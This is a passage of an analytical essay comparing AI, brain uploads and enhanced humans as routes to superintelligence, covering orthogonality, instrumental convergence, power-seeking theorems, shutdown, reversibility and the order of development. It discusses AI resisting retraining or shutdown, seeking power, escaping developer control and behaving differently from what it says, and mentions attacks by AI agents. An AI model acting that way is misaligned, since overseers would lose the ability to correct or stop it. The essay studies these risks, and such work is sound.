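If greater intelligence made minds kinder, premise 5 would fail for all three pathways. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. For example, a mind could be superb at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

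Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not depend on morality being a matter of opinion. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

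In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence might know which goals are moral and still have no reason to adopt them. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because that would make their own team less likely to win. In most situations, a mind with a bad goal likewise has a reason to keep it. This argument applies even if greater intelligence brings greater moral knowledge. Intelligent people tend to know more about most things, so presumably they know more about morality too. Few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, but this is weak evidence, since many of those scientists were Jewish and the Nazis persecuted them.

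*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. Organisms evolved to perceive, learn and reason about what they needed to survive and flourish, so their intelligence was never neutral. This fairly describes brains, and therefore amplified humans and uploads, but it less clearly applies to a system that engineers train to complete tasks. Even if every intelligence must have some values, those values need not include concern for humans.

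Benevolence might not be enough either. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), Pearce considers a superintelligence that understands every creature's experience from the inside. Such a mind would have no special reason to favour humans, and he doubts it would want people to remain the meat-eating killers they are now.

The orthogonality thesis is plausible as a claim about which minds are possible, but it does not show which ones people will make. Bostrom concedes this, though he thinks a mind with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This argument was more convincing before developers began training models on human writing. To judge a particular pathway, one has to look at how its minds get their goals.

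### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares them to fuel, which nearly all drivers have to stop for, whatever their destination. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources a mind would use. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more resources to check its count, if it lost nothing it cared about by doing so.

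If the argument is right, a runaway mind would be dangerous even if it had no wish to hurt anyone, since people use resources and might switch it off. But Bostrom adds that acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with poor technology, or for one whose rivals have already taken what is available.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone so much that humanity permanently loses control. For example, Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that showing survival is useful to most agents does not show that they would resist shutdown to a catastrophic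 degree.

Mathematicians have tried to fill this gap by counting goals. In a simplified version of a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If it is equally likely to rank any of the ten first, it will prefer to stay on 90% of the time. Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with 1,000 harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways and can never leave. By the same count, the agent will now choose Dreamland about 99% of the time. If that is right, adding harmless states is an easy fix for the danger, but if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

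In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. He proves that agents with randomly chosen goals are more likely to pick options that give them more power, in some precise senses of "power". But many options cannot be ranked in this way, and predicting which of them an agent will prefer requires knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first ability. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives that outcome a chance of one half instead of one third.

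Near-absolute power is different, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful to almost everyone. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power. On this view, it predicts much less about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet life. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 4. The same AI or upload could cooperate with others in a society where power is balanced, but be dangerous if it were a year ahead of everyone else.

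Tarsney also allows that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. One agent's power does not always come at another's expense, but agents that want different things and will not give way do compete for power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving them. An AI with that bias would have a reason to resist retraining even if it did not want to rule anyone.

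The theorems assume near-total ignorance of the agent's goals. This is reasonable for an unknown artificial mind, but much less so for an upload, whose friends may have known it for decades.

### What a human origin protects

The case for trusting uploads and enhanced humans is that they already have the kind of motives that AI developers have to create by training. Most people care about their families, feel some sympathy for strangers and dislike cruelty. Thorstad observes that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity and most find the idea unappealing. If an upload keeps the original person's motives, as Bostrom thinks it might even after considerable enhancement, choosing carefully whom to upload would make it much safer.

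Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three reasons a more intelligent mind might treat people well. It might find good behaviour useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these could be relied on in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. Although they wrote about AI, the same three possibilities are a good way to test whether a human origin makes a mind more likely to treat people well.

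Good behaviour is useful to a mind that others can reward and punish. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Fox said that people may be unable to monitor or punish a superintelligence, and gave human treatment of horses as an example of how little such incentives protect the weaker side. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an entry that Fox helped to write, adds that kindness to humans is useful to an AI only when the two are roughly equal in power. Despite its human origin, an upload that controlled its own hardware would have as little to fear from the police as an AI would. An amplified human would remain vulnerable, because they would still have to eat, sleep and live somewhere.

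Cannon doubts that the example of horses is so bleak, because the animal rights movement shows that people can come to care more about weaker creatures without being threatened by them. This is some evidence that humans have a benevolent disposition, the second of Fox and Shulman's possibilities. But factory farming has grown alongside concern for animals, which suggests that people can have such a disposition and still put convenience first.

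The disposition would also have to last once its holder gained power. Laws, rivals and the opinion of neighbours restrain most people, and nobody knows how much of their decency would remain without them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic if they had much more power. One counterargument on the list is that this applies to anything that empowers humans, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous. This matters for comparing the pathways, because the argument applies fully to uploads and amplified humans. A decent person might even seize power for decent reasons, such as fear that somebody worse would take it first.

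How much this matters depends on how many people have the power. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse absolute power disastrously. If a single upload of a randomly chosen person became a singleton, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%. Among 1,000 enhanced people, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such person, but the others could oppose them. In a real project, the risk from a single upload would be higher than 0.1%, because the people who fight hardest to be uploaded first are not a random sample.

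Fox and Shulman's third possibility, valuing human welfare for its own sake, is where humans differ most from the AI Fox had in mind. People often begin to cooperate for their own benefit and come to value cooperation in itself. According to the LessWrong entry, a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Humans are less protective of their goals. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting to care about that particular child although they do not yet.

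This openness is attractive in a person, but it can change values for the worse as well as for the better. An upload that did not guard its values could become kinder after a conversation, or ruthless after a subjective century of running an empire. An AI that guarded its goals perfectly would keep them whether or not its developers had got them right. Bostrom also warns that uploading and later enhancement could easily corrupt a person's values. A human origin therefore gives good reason for confidence early in the enhancement process, but much less after many rounds.

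### Noticing and undoing a mistake

Premise 6 depends on whether people would notice something going wrong, have time to act, and still be able to stop it. The table compares the pathways on these questions and on the features that most affect the answers.

| | Amplified humans | Uploads | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | About 25 years for genetic methods | Possibly hours per round of testing, once uploads exist | About three months for a newly trained system, less for changes to an existing one |
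| Source of goals | Human nature and upbringing | One person's mind, then editing and selection | Training, including human writing and whatever developers reward |
| Number of actors | Many for embryo selection, few for stem-cell methods | Very few at first, more if scans spread or leak | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Warning | Decades | Years before the first upload, then perhaps days | Months to a few years, with much of the evidence inside companies |
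| Reversibility | High for the programme, none for people already born, though their advantage fades | High while others control the hardware and a saved original, low afterwards | High while developers control every copy, low afterwards |

The entries for amplified humans follow mostly from biology. Any clinic that offers IVF could use embryo screening, so no single actor controls the method. The results would be easy to see, because the children would go to school and take examinations. A government could ban further selection within a year. The ban would not affect people already born, and it would be monstrous to try to get rid of them, but their advantage would fade as they had children with unenhanced partners. A single state that ran stem-cell selection in secret would be harder to notice, but the first children it produced would still need about two decades to become dangerous.

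For uploads, the cycle time in the table is how long one round of tests would take at 100 times human speed, though a round might not find an improvement. Few groups could afford a whole-brain scan and the thousands of chips needed to run the result, and outsiders would probably see somebody emulate a mouse years before a human. After the first successful human scan, they might have only days of warning if fast hardware was already available.

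Uploads would be much easier to correct than living people, because engineers could pause an upload, compare it with a saved copy of the original and go back to that copy if its character had changed. But pausing an upload against its will might wrong it, and many people would regard deletion as killing. A court that recognised uploads as persons might forbid these safety measures. Competition could also end them. Shulman points out that a country that restricted its most productive uploads might soon have to choose between dropping its rules and being overpowered.

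AI has the fewest such obstacles today, since developers retrain and retire systems all the time. The number of actors is harder to judge. DeepSeek's success suggests that others can follow the leaders closely, but a company whose AI did all its research might widen its lead. Warning signs have already appeared, including the attacks by AI agents in July 2026, but outsiders depend on the companies for much of the evidence. According to Grace's summary, a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace, and firms and academics might resist suggestions that their research was dangerous.

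Warning is useful only if people can respond in time. Another argument listed by AI Impacts is that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices about them, although AI might also help people decide faster. The problem would be about as severe with uploads running at 100 times human speed. With both AI and uploads, mistakes become much harder to reverse once copies are running on hardware that nobody else controls. An upload at that point might still listen to an argument or remember a friend, which would be some help but much less reliable than an off switch.

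### Four minds on the boundary

The table treats the pathways as separate, but some possible minds do not fit a single column. These minds help show whether the danger comes from the pathway itself or from how much a mind differs from an ordinary human one.

If engineers edited an upload until nothing of the original person remained, there would be no more reason to trust it than an AI of unknown origin, even though it began with human goals. There may be less, since people who knew the original might keep trusting it out of habit. Each edit might have looked safe. But if each of 100 edits has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious change in values that the tests miss, the upload has only a 37% chance of avoiding such a change. In this case, nearly all of the risk from bad goals comes from the degree of alteration. The pathway still determines the speed, because even the unedited upload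 could run fast and copy itself.

Engineers building an AI from brain algorithms might copy the way the cortex learns but leave out the circuits behind affection, fear and shame. The AI would then think like a human without having human motives, a possibility that concerned Barrett and Baum. Its safety would depend on which parts of the brain the engineers copied, rather than how far they had altered a person's mind, because there was never a person to alter. A crude emulation that preserved someone's sympathy for others could be safer than a far more accurate model of the cortex alone, although nobody yet knows how to separate sympathy from the rest of a brain.

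It is uncertain how much a language model can inherit from the human writing it is trained on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and said that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about how it would act, as the British test of July 2026 showed.

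A language model might also be safe even if its motives are not like a person's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares language models with programs that recognise images, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Strange motives might similarly produce good behaviour in new situations. The comparison is encouraging for ordinary tasks, but nobody could safely include a real chance to take power in a model's training. Language models are a reason not to judge risk by pathway alone, since they are AIs that have absorbed a great deal from people, or by resemblance to humans, since a model can sound very human and still have motives unlike a person's.

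The last case is a person whose implant does most of their thinking. This person is legally and biologically an amplified human, but the implant could change much faster than the table's 25-year cycle time, because its maker could update the software overnight. A fault could also affect every user at once. Whether the person still had the human goals listed in the table would depend on how they used the implant. AI Impacts notes, in a counterargument to one of its ten arguments, that people do not generally lose control of their lives by owning software that is far better than they are at particular tasks. Someone who decided what they wanted and let the implant work out how to get it would be much like a person with a very good calculator. If the implant also suggested what to want, and the person almost always agreed, the human brain would do little more than approve the implant's choices.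 One rough test would be to switch the implant off for a month and see whether its owner still endorsed the plans they had made with it.

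## Whether one pathway leads to another, and which should come first

The three pathways share researchers, hardware and ideas, so progress on one usually helps the others. Enhanced scientists would work faster on both brain emulation and AI. Emulation research produces models of brain circuits that AI developers can borrow. Uploads could write AI software, and a capable enough AI could design brain scanners or gene therapies. Whichever technology arrives first, somebody will probably build advanced AI eventually. Plans to develop uploads or enhanced humans first are therefore usually meant to make the later arrival of AI safer.

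### Choosing the order

Differential technological development, which Bostrom recommended in 2002, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. It does not require anyone to give up a technology permanently. A laboratory that can make vaccines quickly is much more useful if it opens before somebody engineers a new pathogen than after.

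The policy works only if people can speed up one technology without speeding up the other by nearly as much. Suppose AI would arrive in 2035 and a protective technology in 2040. If a funder brings the protective technology forward by six years, it arrives first, provided the same research brings AI forward by less than a year. If the research brings AI forward by two years, AI still comes first and everyone has less time to prepare. Much of the dispute about uploads is about how much research on them would speed up AI.

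### Uploads as a place to work on AI safety

In Bostrom's 2002 catalogue, the arrival of uploads before human-level AI is the setting for a disaster, in which one egoistic upload takes over. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the same order as an opportunity. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability at most kinds of thinking.)

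They asked their audience to imagine an arms race in which one side leads by about four years, as the United States did with the nuclear bomb. If the leader developed uploads first and could run them at 1,000 times human speed, its uploaded researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build a safe AI before the rival caught up. At 100 times human speed, they would have 400.

Salamon and Shulman did not expect uploads to be a lasting alternative to AI, because if human researchers can design AI, uploaded ones can design it sooner. They thought the present situation was also unstable, and that the world would eventually settle into one of a few lasting states: extinction, totalitarian rule, or an intelligence explosion that people either control or fail to control. Developing uploads first is worthwhile only if it makes a good outcome more likely. Salamon, who gave the talk,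 thought it probably would.

One reason was that uploads would resemble people, so engineers could prepare much of the safety system before the technology arrived. As in Shulman's superorganisms, a project could also test a saved upload exhaustively and then give it a narrow role in which it was predictable. Salamon compared this to the panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time. She called it dystopian and accepted that moral objections might rule it out. Uploads might also take a longer view than other people because they could live indefinitely and would already have experienced one radical change in technology.

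Fast uploads would also find it easier to supervise AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would have nearly 17 subjective minutes to react to something an AI did in one second. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up as their computers improved, so they would not fall behind as destruction became easier.

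But experiments would go no faster, and a three-month training run would feel like 250 years to the uploads. They could inspect existing AI systems very quickly but would have to wait for each new one to finish training. The 4,000 years therefore apply only to the parts of AI safety that need thought alone, and nobody knows how large those parts are. The leading project would also have to spend its time on safety rather than weapons or profit, and its uploads would have to keep their values for centuries of subjective time. A rival that stole the files could erase most of the lead by running the same minds at the same speed.

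### Two transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that if uploads come first, humanity has to survive two very dangerous transitions, the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI. If AI comes first and turns out well, humanity has only one to survive, because a friendly superintelligence can help people manage the arrival of uploads.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of existential catastrophe is 30% if AI comes first. Suppose also that the transition to uploads carries a 10% risk, and that the later transition to AI carries a risk of x for a civilisation that has survived the first. The total risk with uploads first is then

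0.10 + 0.90x.

If x were still 30%, the total would be 37%, so having uploads first would make things worse. For the total to be below 30%, x has to be below 0.20/0.90, or about 22%. Uploads would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a quarter to make up for the risk they add.

More generally, if a is the risk with AI first and u is the risk from the upload transition, x has to be below (a − u)/(1 − u). The table gives this limit for several combinations of a and u.

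| Risk if AI comes first | Upload transition risk of 5% | Upload transition risk of 10% | Upload transition risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Uploads first is never safer | Uploads first is never safer |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 50% |

Two people who agree about uploads can still prefer different orders because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI will probably be disastrous can justify a 10% risk from uploads even if developing them first would make the later transition to AI only slightly safer. If that person instead put the AI risk at 10%, they should want uploads first only if uploads are nearly harmless and also make AI much safer.

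The usual reason for preferring uploads is that they would have human values, but those values mainly reduce the 10%. They do less to reduce x, because kind designers can still build an AI that is not kind. To reduce x, uploads would have to be better than present-day people at solving the technical problem or at agreeing not to rush. Salamon and Shulman gave reasons to expect both. But uploads might be worse at agreeing not to rush if they lived in the subsistence economy that Hanson describes, where any firm that built a cheaper worker would take the market.

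### Partial emulations on the way

The arithmetic so far depends on somebody being able to choose the order. Salamon was least sure about this part of the plan. She and Shulman wrote that emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience to interpret the images. They thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the input that extra money could most easily help. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon and Shulman left open which technology would gain more. According to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, he thought it "fairly likely" that AI would arrive first even if emulation progressed quickly, because developers could build AI from partial emulations.

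Some critics go further and argue that research towards whole brain emulation is harmful by default. They accept that a faithful upload would be extremely valuable and might even be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI, but they worry about what the research would produce first. Researchers can study many aspects of a brain separately, such as how one type of neuron changes with experience or how a small patch of cortex processes signals. Some aspects are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to reproduce some in software long before they can reproduce them all. A program that learned as the cortex does but had none of a person's character would be useless as an upload but might be very useful to an AI company.

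On this view, emulation research starts doing harm partway through but brings benefits only at the end. Projects this difficult often stop halfway, and an emulation project that did so could leave the world worse off than one that solved none of the problem.

Supporters of emulation have suggested ways round the difficulty, such as using machine learning to fill in whatever researchers cannot measure, so that a complete upload arrives sooner. But it is much easier to train a program to be useful than to train it to think like a particular person, so these additions would tend to make the emulation more capable but not more human. A patched emulation might behave like the original for 30 seconds but diverge from it over a week. At a 2019 workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn similarly suggested that some highly capable emulations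 might not be quite human, and that giving up part of their humanity might bring them some other advantage.

Another suggestion is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower processes by which it learns. That would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but an upload that could not form new memories would be little more useful than a language model. A project could also work in secret until it had a complete human upload. But it would have to keep its methods from leaking for many years while depending on specialists who change jobs and on discoveries made elsewhere. Even news that a method worked would help competitors.

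The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, also asked at the workshop whether emulation research might reveal how to build a superintelligent AI. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that it might not help AI much, because copying a brain requires knowing how individual neurons work but not how the whole brain thinks. Language models give some support to this, since their developers can read every number inside them and still do not know how they produce most of their answers. However, an AI company could use a piece of simulated cortex without understanding it, by enlarging it, training it on useful tasks and seeing whether it worked.

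Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees that a project to build full human uploads would probably do harm, but he defends connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method and is the part AI developers would want, while a separate "steering" system, in regions such as the hypothalamus, produces innate drives like hunger, loneliness and compassion. He thinks a wiring map of the whole brain would tell AI developers little that is new, because tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex and because a map records a brain's state at one moment rather than how it learns.

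The steering system is much less well understood. Byrnes describes it as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, of which laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map would show which groups to study first, and could help researchers learn how compassion works in people and whether an AI could have something like it. AI companies have little reason to do this work, because they can build a capable system without it.

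This distinction is persuasive if the brain divides so neatly, and it shows why "brain emulation research" is too broad a label for a funding decision. Byrnes's critics reply that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and that people have often justified AI research as good for safety when its main effect was to speed up AI. Funders have been poor at telling the difference. Byrnes accepts this history but would rather examine each project more sceptically than reject them all. He also worries less than his critics about losing a little time, because he does not expect anybody to delay AI indefinitely and thinks people will need a solution eventually.

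Other defenders of emulation say that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience. The critics have a good answer. If an upload could do something important that AI cannot yet do, that ability would have existed in a computer without a trustworthy person attached to it shortly before the upload was finished. If AI could already do everything an upload could, the upload would not be much help. The one gap in this reply is that such an upload might still be valuable because people could trust it.

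The earlier arithmetic also changes because an attempt to produce uploads before AI might fail. Suppose success would lower the later AI risk from 30% to 15%, making the total risk 23.5% when the risk from uploads is included. Suppose also that failure would bring AI forward and raise its risk from 30% to 32%. The attempt would then reduce the overall risk only if it had at least a 24% chance of success.

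### Whether uploads could arrive in time

On present trends the chance is far lower than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) concludes that human uploads are decades away unless advanced AI helps to make them. It quotes an estimate by Max Schons, a leader of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. That emulation would probably have fixed connections and be unable to learn. The assessment forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and many forecasters have since moved their forecasts earlier.

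If a superintelligent AI existed tomorrow, it could remove many of the obstacles, such as errors in the wiring map, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Someone would then have to learn from these experiments how each kind of neuron changes over hours and days, test the whole method on mice, and only then scan a human brain, because the scan destroys it. The assessment estimates that this would take about six months if everything works the first time, and could easily take more than a year. A year could be a very long time during a fast takeoff.

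The first uploads might also be much less impressive than Salamon and Shulman hoped. The assessment estimates that one would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and run at up to about five times human speed. Its speed is limited because the parts of the simulation have to stay in step. The software has to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time. At 100 times human speed, all the chips would have to finish each update and exchange the results within one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

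A plan that depends on uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would change greatly if they ran only five times faster. A four-year lead would then give each upload 20 years of thinking time rather than 4,000. At $40,000 an hour, running one upload for those four years would cost about $1.4 billion. Running a hundred would cost $140 billion and provide 2,000 years of thinking time in total, which 500 ordinary researchers could provide over the same period at a tiny fraction of the cost. The uploads would still have an advantage on problems that need one person to think continuously for 20 years. These figures describe roughly what engineers could do with today's chips, and better hardware and simpler models of neurons could raise the speed.

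The assessment also gives reasons to doubt that an upload would be easier to trust than an AI. Common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change people's memory and temperament, so slightly wrong rules for how neurons learn might produce an upload that was in effect permanently drunk. Developers can also inspect and test an AI far more thoroughly than anybody has tested a person. I think this comparison is too favourable to AI, because testing did not prevent the attacks of July 2026, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a scan of a good person would produce a good upload.

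Uploads could still matter if governments halted AI development long enough for engineers to finish them. The assessment models how much it would help to start early. Let h be the monthly rate at which the halt is liable to collapse, and T the number of months needed to make uploads. The halt lasts long enough with probability e^(−hT), so finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of success by about hΔe^(−hT). This gain is largest when h equals 1/T. It is small if the halt is very stable, because the uploads will be finished in time anyway, or very fragile, because the halt will collapse well before they are ready.

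If T is 12 months and $100 million spent today brings uploads forward by 0.3 months, the largest possible gain is about 0.9 percentage points. The expected benefit is very small, because the assessment gives only a 1% chance that the world will agree on a halt and that uploads will then be useful. It also estimates that the same $100 million would bring AI forward by only about a day on average. Critics of emulation research are worried about a discovery that would save AI developers far more time, and the average doesn't rule that out, though it suggests that they have exaggerated the harm. A 1% chance of a discovery that saved 100 days, and no effect otherwise, would also average one day.

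### Smarter people first

Enhanced humans look like a gentler way to prepare for AI than uploads, because nobody has to die to make them and they cannot copy themselves. Yudkowsky (2008) questioned this preference in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The blog post *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009) reprints part of the chapter. He included uploading in "augmentation", and his main example was a plan to scan people into computers and slowly upgrade them before anyone built an AI. He advised asking whether such a plan was possible before asking whether it was desirable, because people become attached to attractive options that turn out not to exist.

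Yudkowsky observed that a brain simulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain handles information, so it needs far more computing power than the brain uses. Anyone with enough hardware for an upload would therefore also have enough for a human-level AI, if they knew how to write one. A person who was uploaded and then upgraded would be competing with AI projects that could use the same computers more efficiently.

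He did not claim to have shown that safe AI was easier than augmentation, and said he might change jobs if he found a technique that was easier and safer. He objected to the "unquestioned assumption" that human enhancement is "easier, safer, and powerful enough to make a difference". No current method meets all three requirements. Embryo selection is fairly easy but weak, while repeated selection in the laboratory might be powerful but has not been tried in humans.

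By 2025 Yudkowsky had become much more favourable to enhancing biological humans. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, sets out their case for enhancement. They think present-day researchers are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI reliably good goals, and, worse, could not tell a real solution from a false one. They do not think the problem is unsolvable.

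Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Experiments usually correct such mistakes eventually, but a mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. They therefore want researchers who can get the answer right from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and expect a plan to work only when it would.

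This is the weakest part of their case. Nobody has met such people, and the historical evidence is not encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention scientists who defend a favourite theory until they die, and those scientists are among the most intelligent people. Greater intelligence might make someone better at finding their mistakes or better at explaining them away. People could partly test this by asking gifted researchers to predict which of their projects will succeed and checking how often they are right.

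Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about motives. An enhanced researcher would have nearly the same brain and emotions as everyone else, and would need to be intelligent enough to design a safe AI but not superintelligent. That avoids most of the value drift that makes heavily altered uploads hard to trust. They accept that people could reasonably worry that the enhanced group would seize power. They would reduce the danger by choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and placing them in an institution with well-designed incentives. Governments have long tried to build such institutions for ordinary people, with mixed results.

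### Faster work on dangerous AI

Byrnes expects researchers with enhanced intelligence to be better both at making AI safe and at making it powerful, which could leave the world in much the same position as before. Bostrom likewise writes in his book that enhanced intelligence could hasten both brain emulation and AI, according to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*.

Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and the knowledge needed to make it safe is 30 years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both kinds of work, AI would arrive in 10 years and the safety knowledge in 15, so AI would still come first. With AI work doubled in speed, they would have to more than triple the speed of safety work to reverse the order.

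There are some reasons to expect amplified humans to help AI safety more than they speed up AI progress. If that progress comes largely from bigger computers and accumulated engineering, while safety depends on a few difficult insights, greater intelligence should help safety more. More intelligent people might also recognise the danger sooner and refuse to add to it. But safety researchers also learn from experiments, and many highly intelligent people who understand the risks already work at AI companies, so it would be unwise to rely on amplification favouring safety.

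Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by making a halt part of the plan. In the example, a halt would stop the 20-year clock and give safety researchers as long as they needed. They write that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even researchers well beyond Einstein's level would probably fail if they had to race the rest of the industry. They want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work after governments have shut down the companies now developing the most advanced AI. They call enhancement only one of several options, though the most promising, and say that people who dislike it can still support the halt.

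Enhancing humans to keep up with AI would take too long. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race against the Model T. Such a horse might be possible in principle, but the car would arrive long before it was ready. Like critics of emulation, they also mention that brain research could spill over into AI. If scientists began to work out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might find a use for the half-finished results before biologists did.

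Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, reached a similar view without assuming a halt. He thought the available enhancements would probably contribute little before human-level AI, and could let people keep up with it for only a few weeks or months afterwards. Enhancement would have to help by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first powerful systems. Enhanced people could help with those decisions if they were adults by then, but a child conceived today will still be too young.

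### What AI's lead changes

Unless governments or companies stop its development, AI will almost certainly come first. The slowdown that Amodei called for in September would not change this. Making AI development two or three times slower might gain a few years, but uploads and enhanced researchers probably need decades.

To give enhanced humans enough time, a halt would have to last until at least the early 2050s, when children selected as embryos now will have grown up, and then continue while they worked on the problem. For uploads, how long the halt must last depends on how capable AI is when it begins. If AI could already greatly speed up neuroscience by then, uploads might take years rather than decades. Salamon and Shulman mentioned this possibility, in which people use an AI they only partly control to create uploads, who then design a more advanced AI.

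This mixed order seems the most realistic way for uploads to help, but it is hard to get right. The AI has to be able to solve problems that have defeated neuroscientists for decades, but not be so capable that it has already escaped human control. Developers would then have to keep it at that level for a year or more, and competitors might not do the same with theirs. An AI that could produce uploads in six months would probably be close to superintelligence, so most of the danger that uploads were supposed to reduce would already have arrived.

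A long halt would also bring dangers. If it covered AI software but not chip manufacturing, hardware would keep accumulating. Salamon and Shulman warned that when software is the last missing piece, the first successful AI could quickly spread to billions of copies. Research could also continue in places that no treaty covers. Partial emulations would matter more during a halt than they do now, because neuroscience might become one of the main remaining sources of new ideas for AI.

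The positive case for developing AI first is that success with it could make the later challenges much easier. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if humanity wins the first round against smarter-than-human intelligence, it can use that intelligence to help in later rounds. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop technologies such as whole brain emulation quickly. AI could presumably also make human enhancement safer by predicting the effects of a genetic change before anyone tried it on a child. This approach depends entirely on people winning the first round without enhancing their own intelligence beforehand.

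AI's lead also means that research on uploads and enhancement is valuable as preparation for AI mainly if people stop AI development for long enough to use it. If AI arrives soon and goes badly, the research will have come too late, and if it goes well, the AI could quickly repeat most of the work and do it better. Someone who thinks a long halt is very unlikely should expect little protection from either technology, though they might still want embryo screening to prevent disease or brain maps to help treat it.
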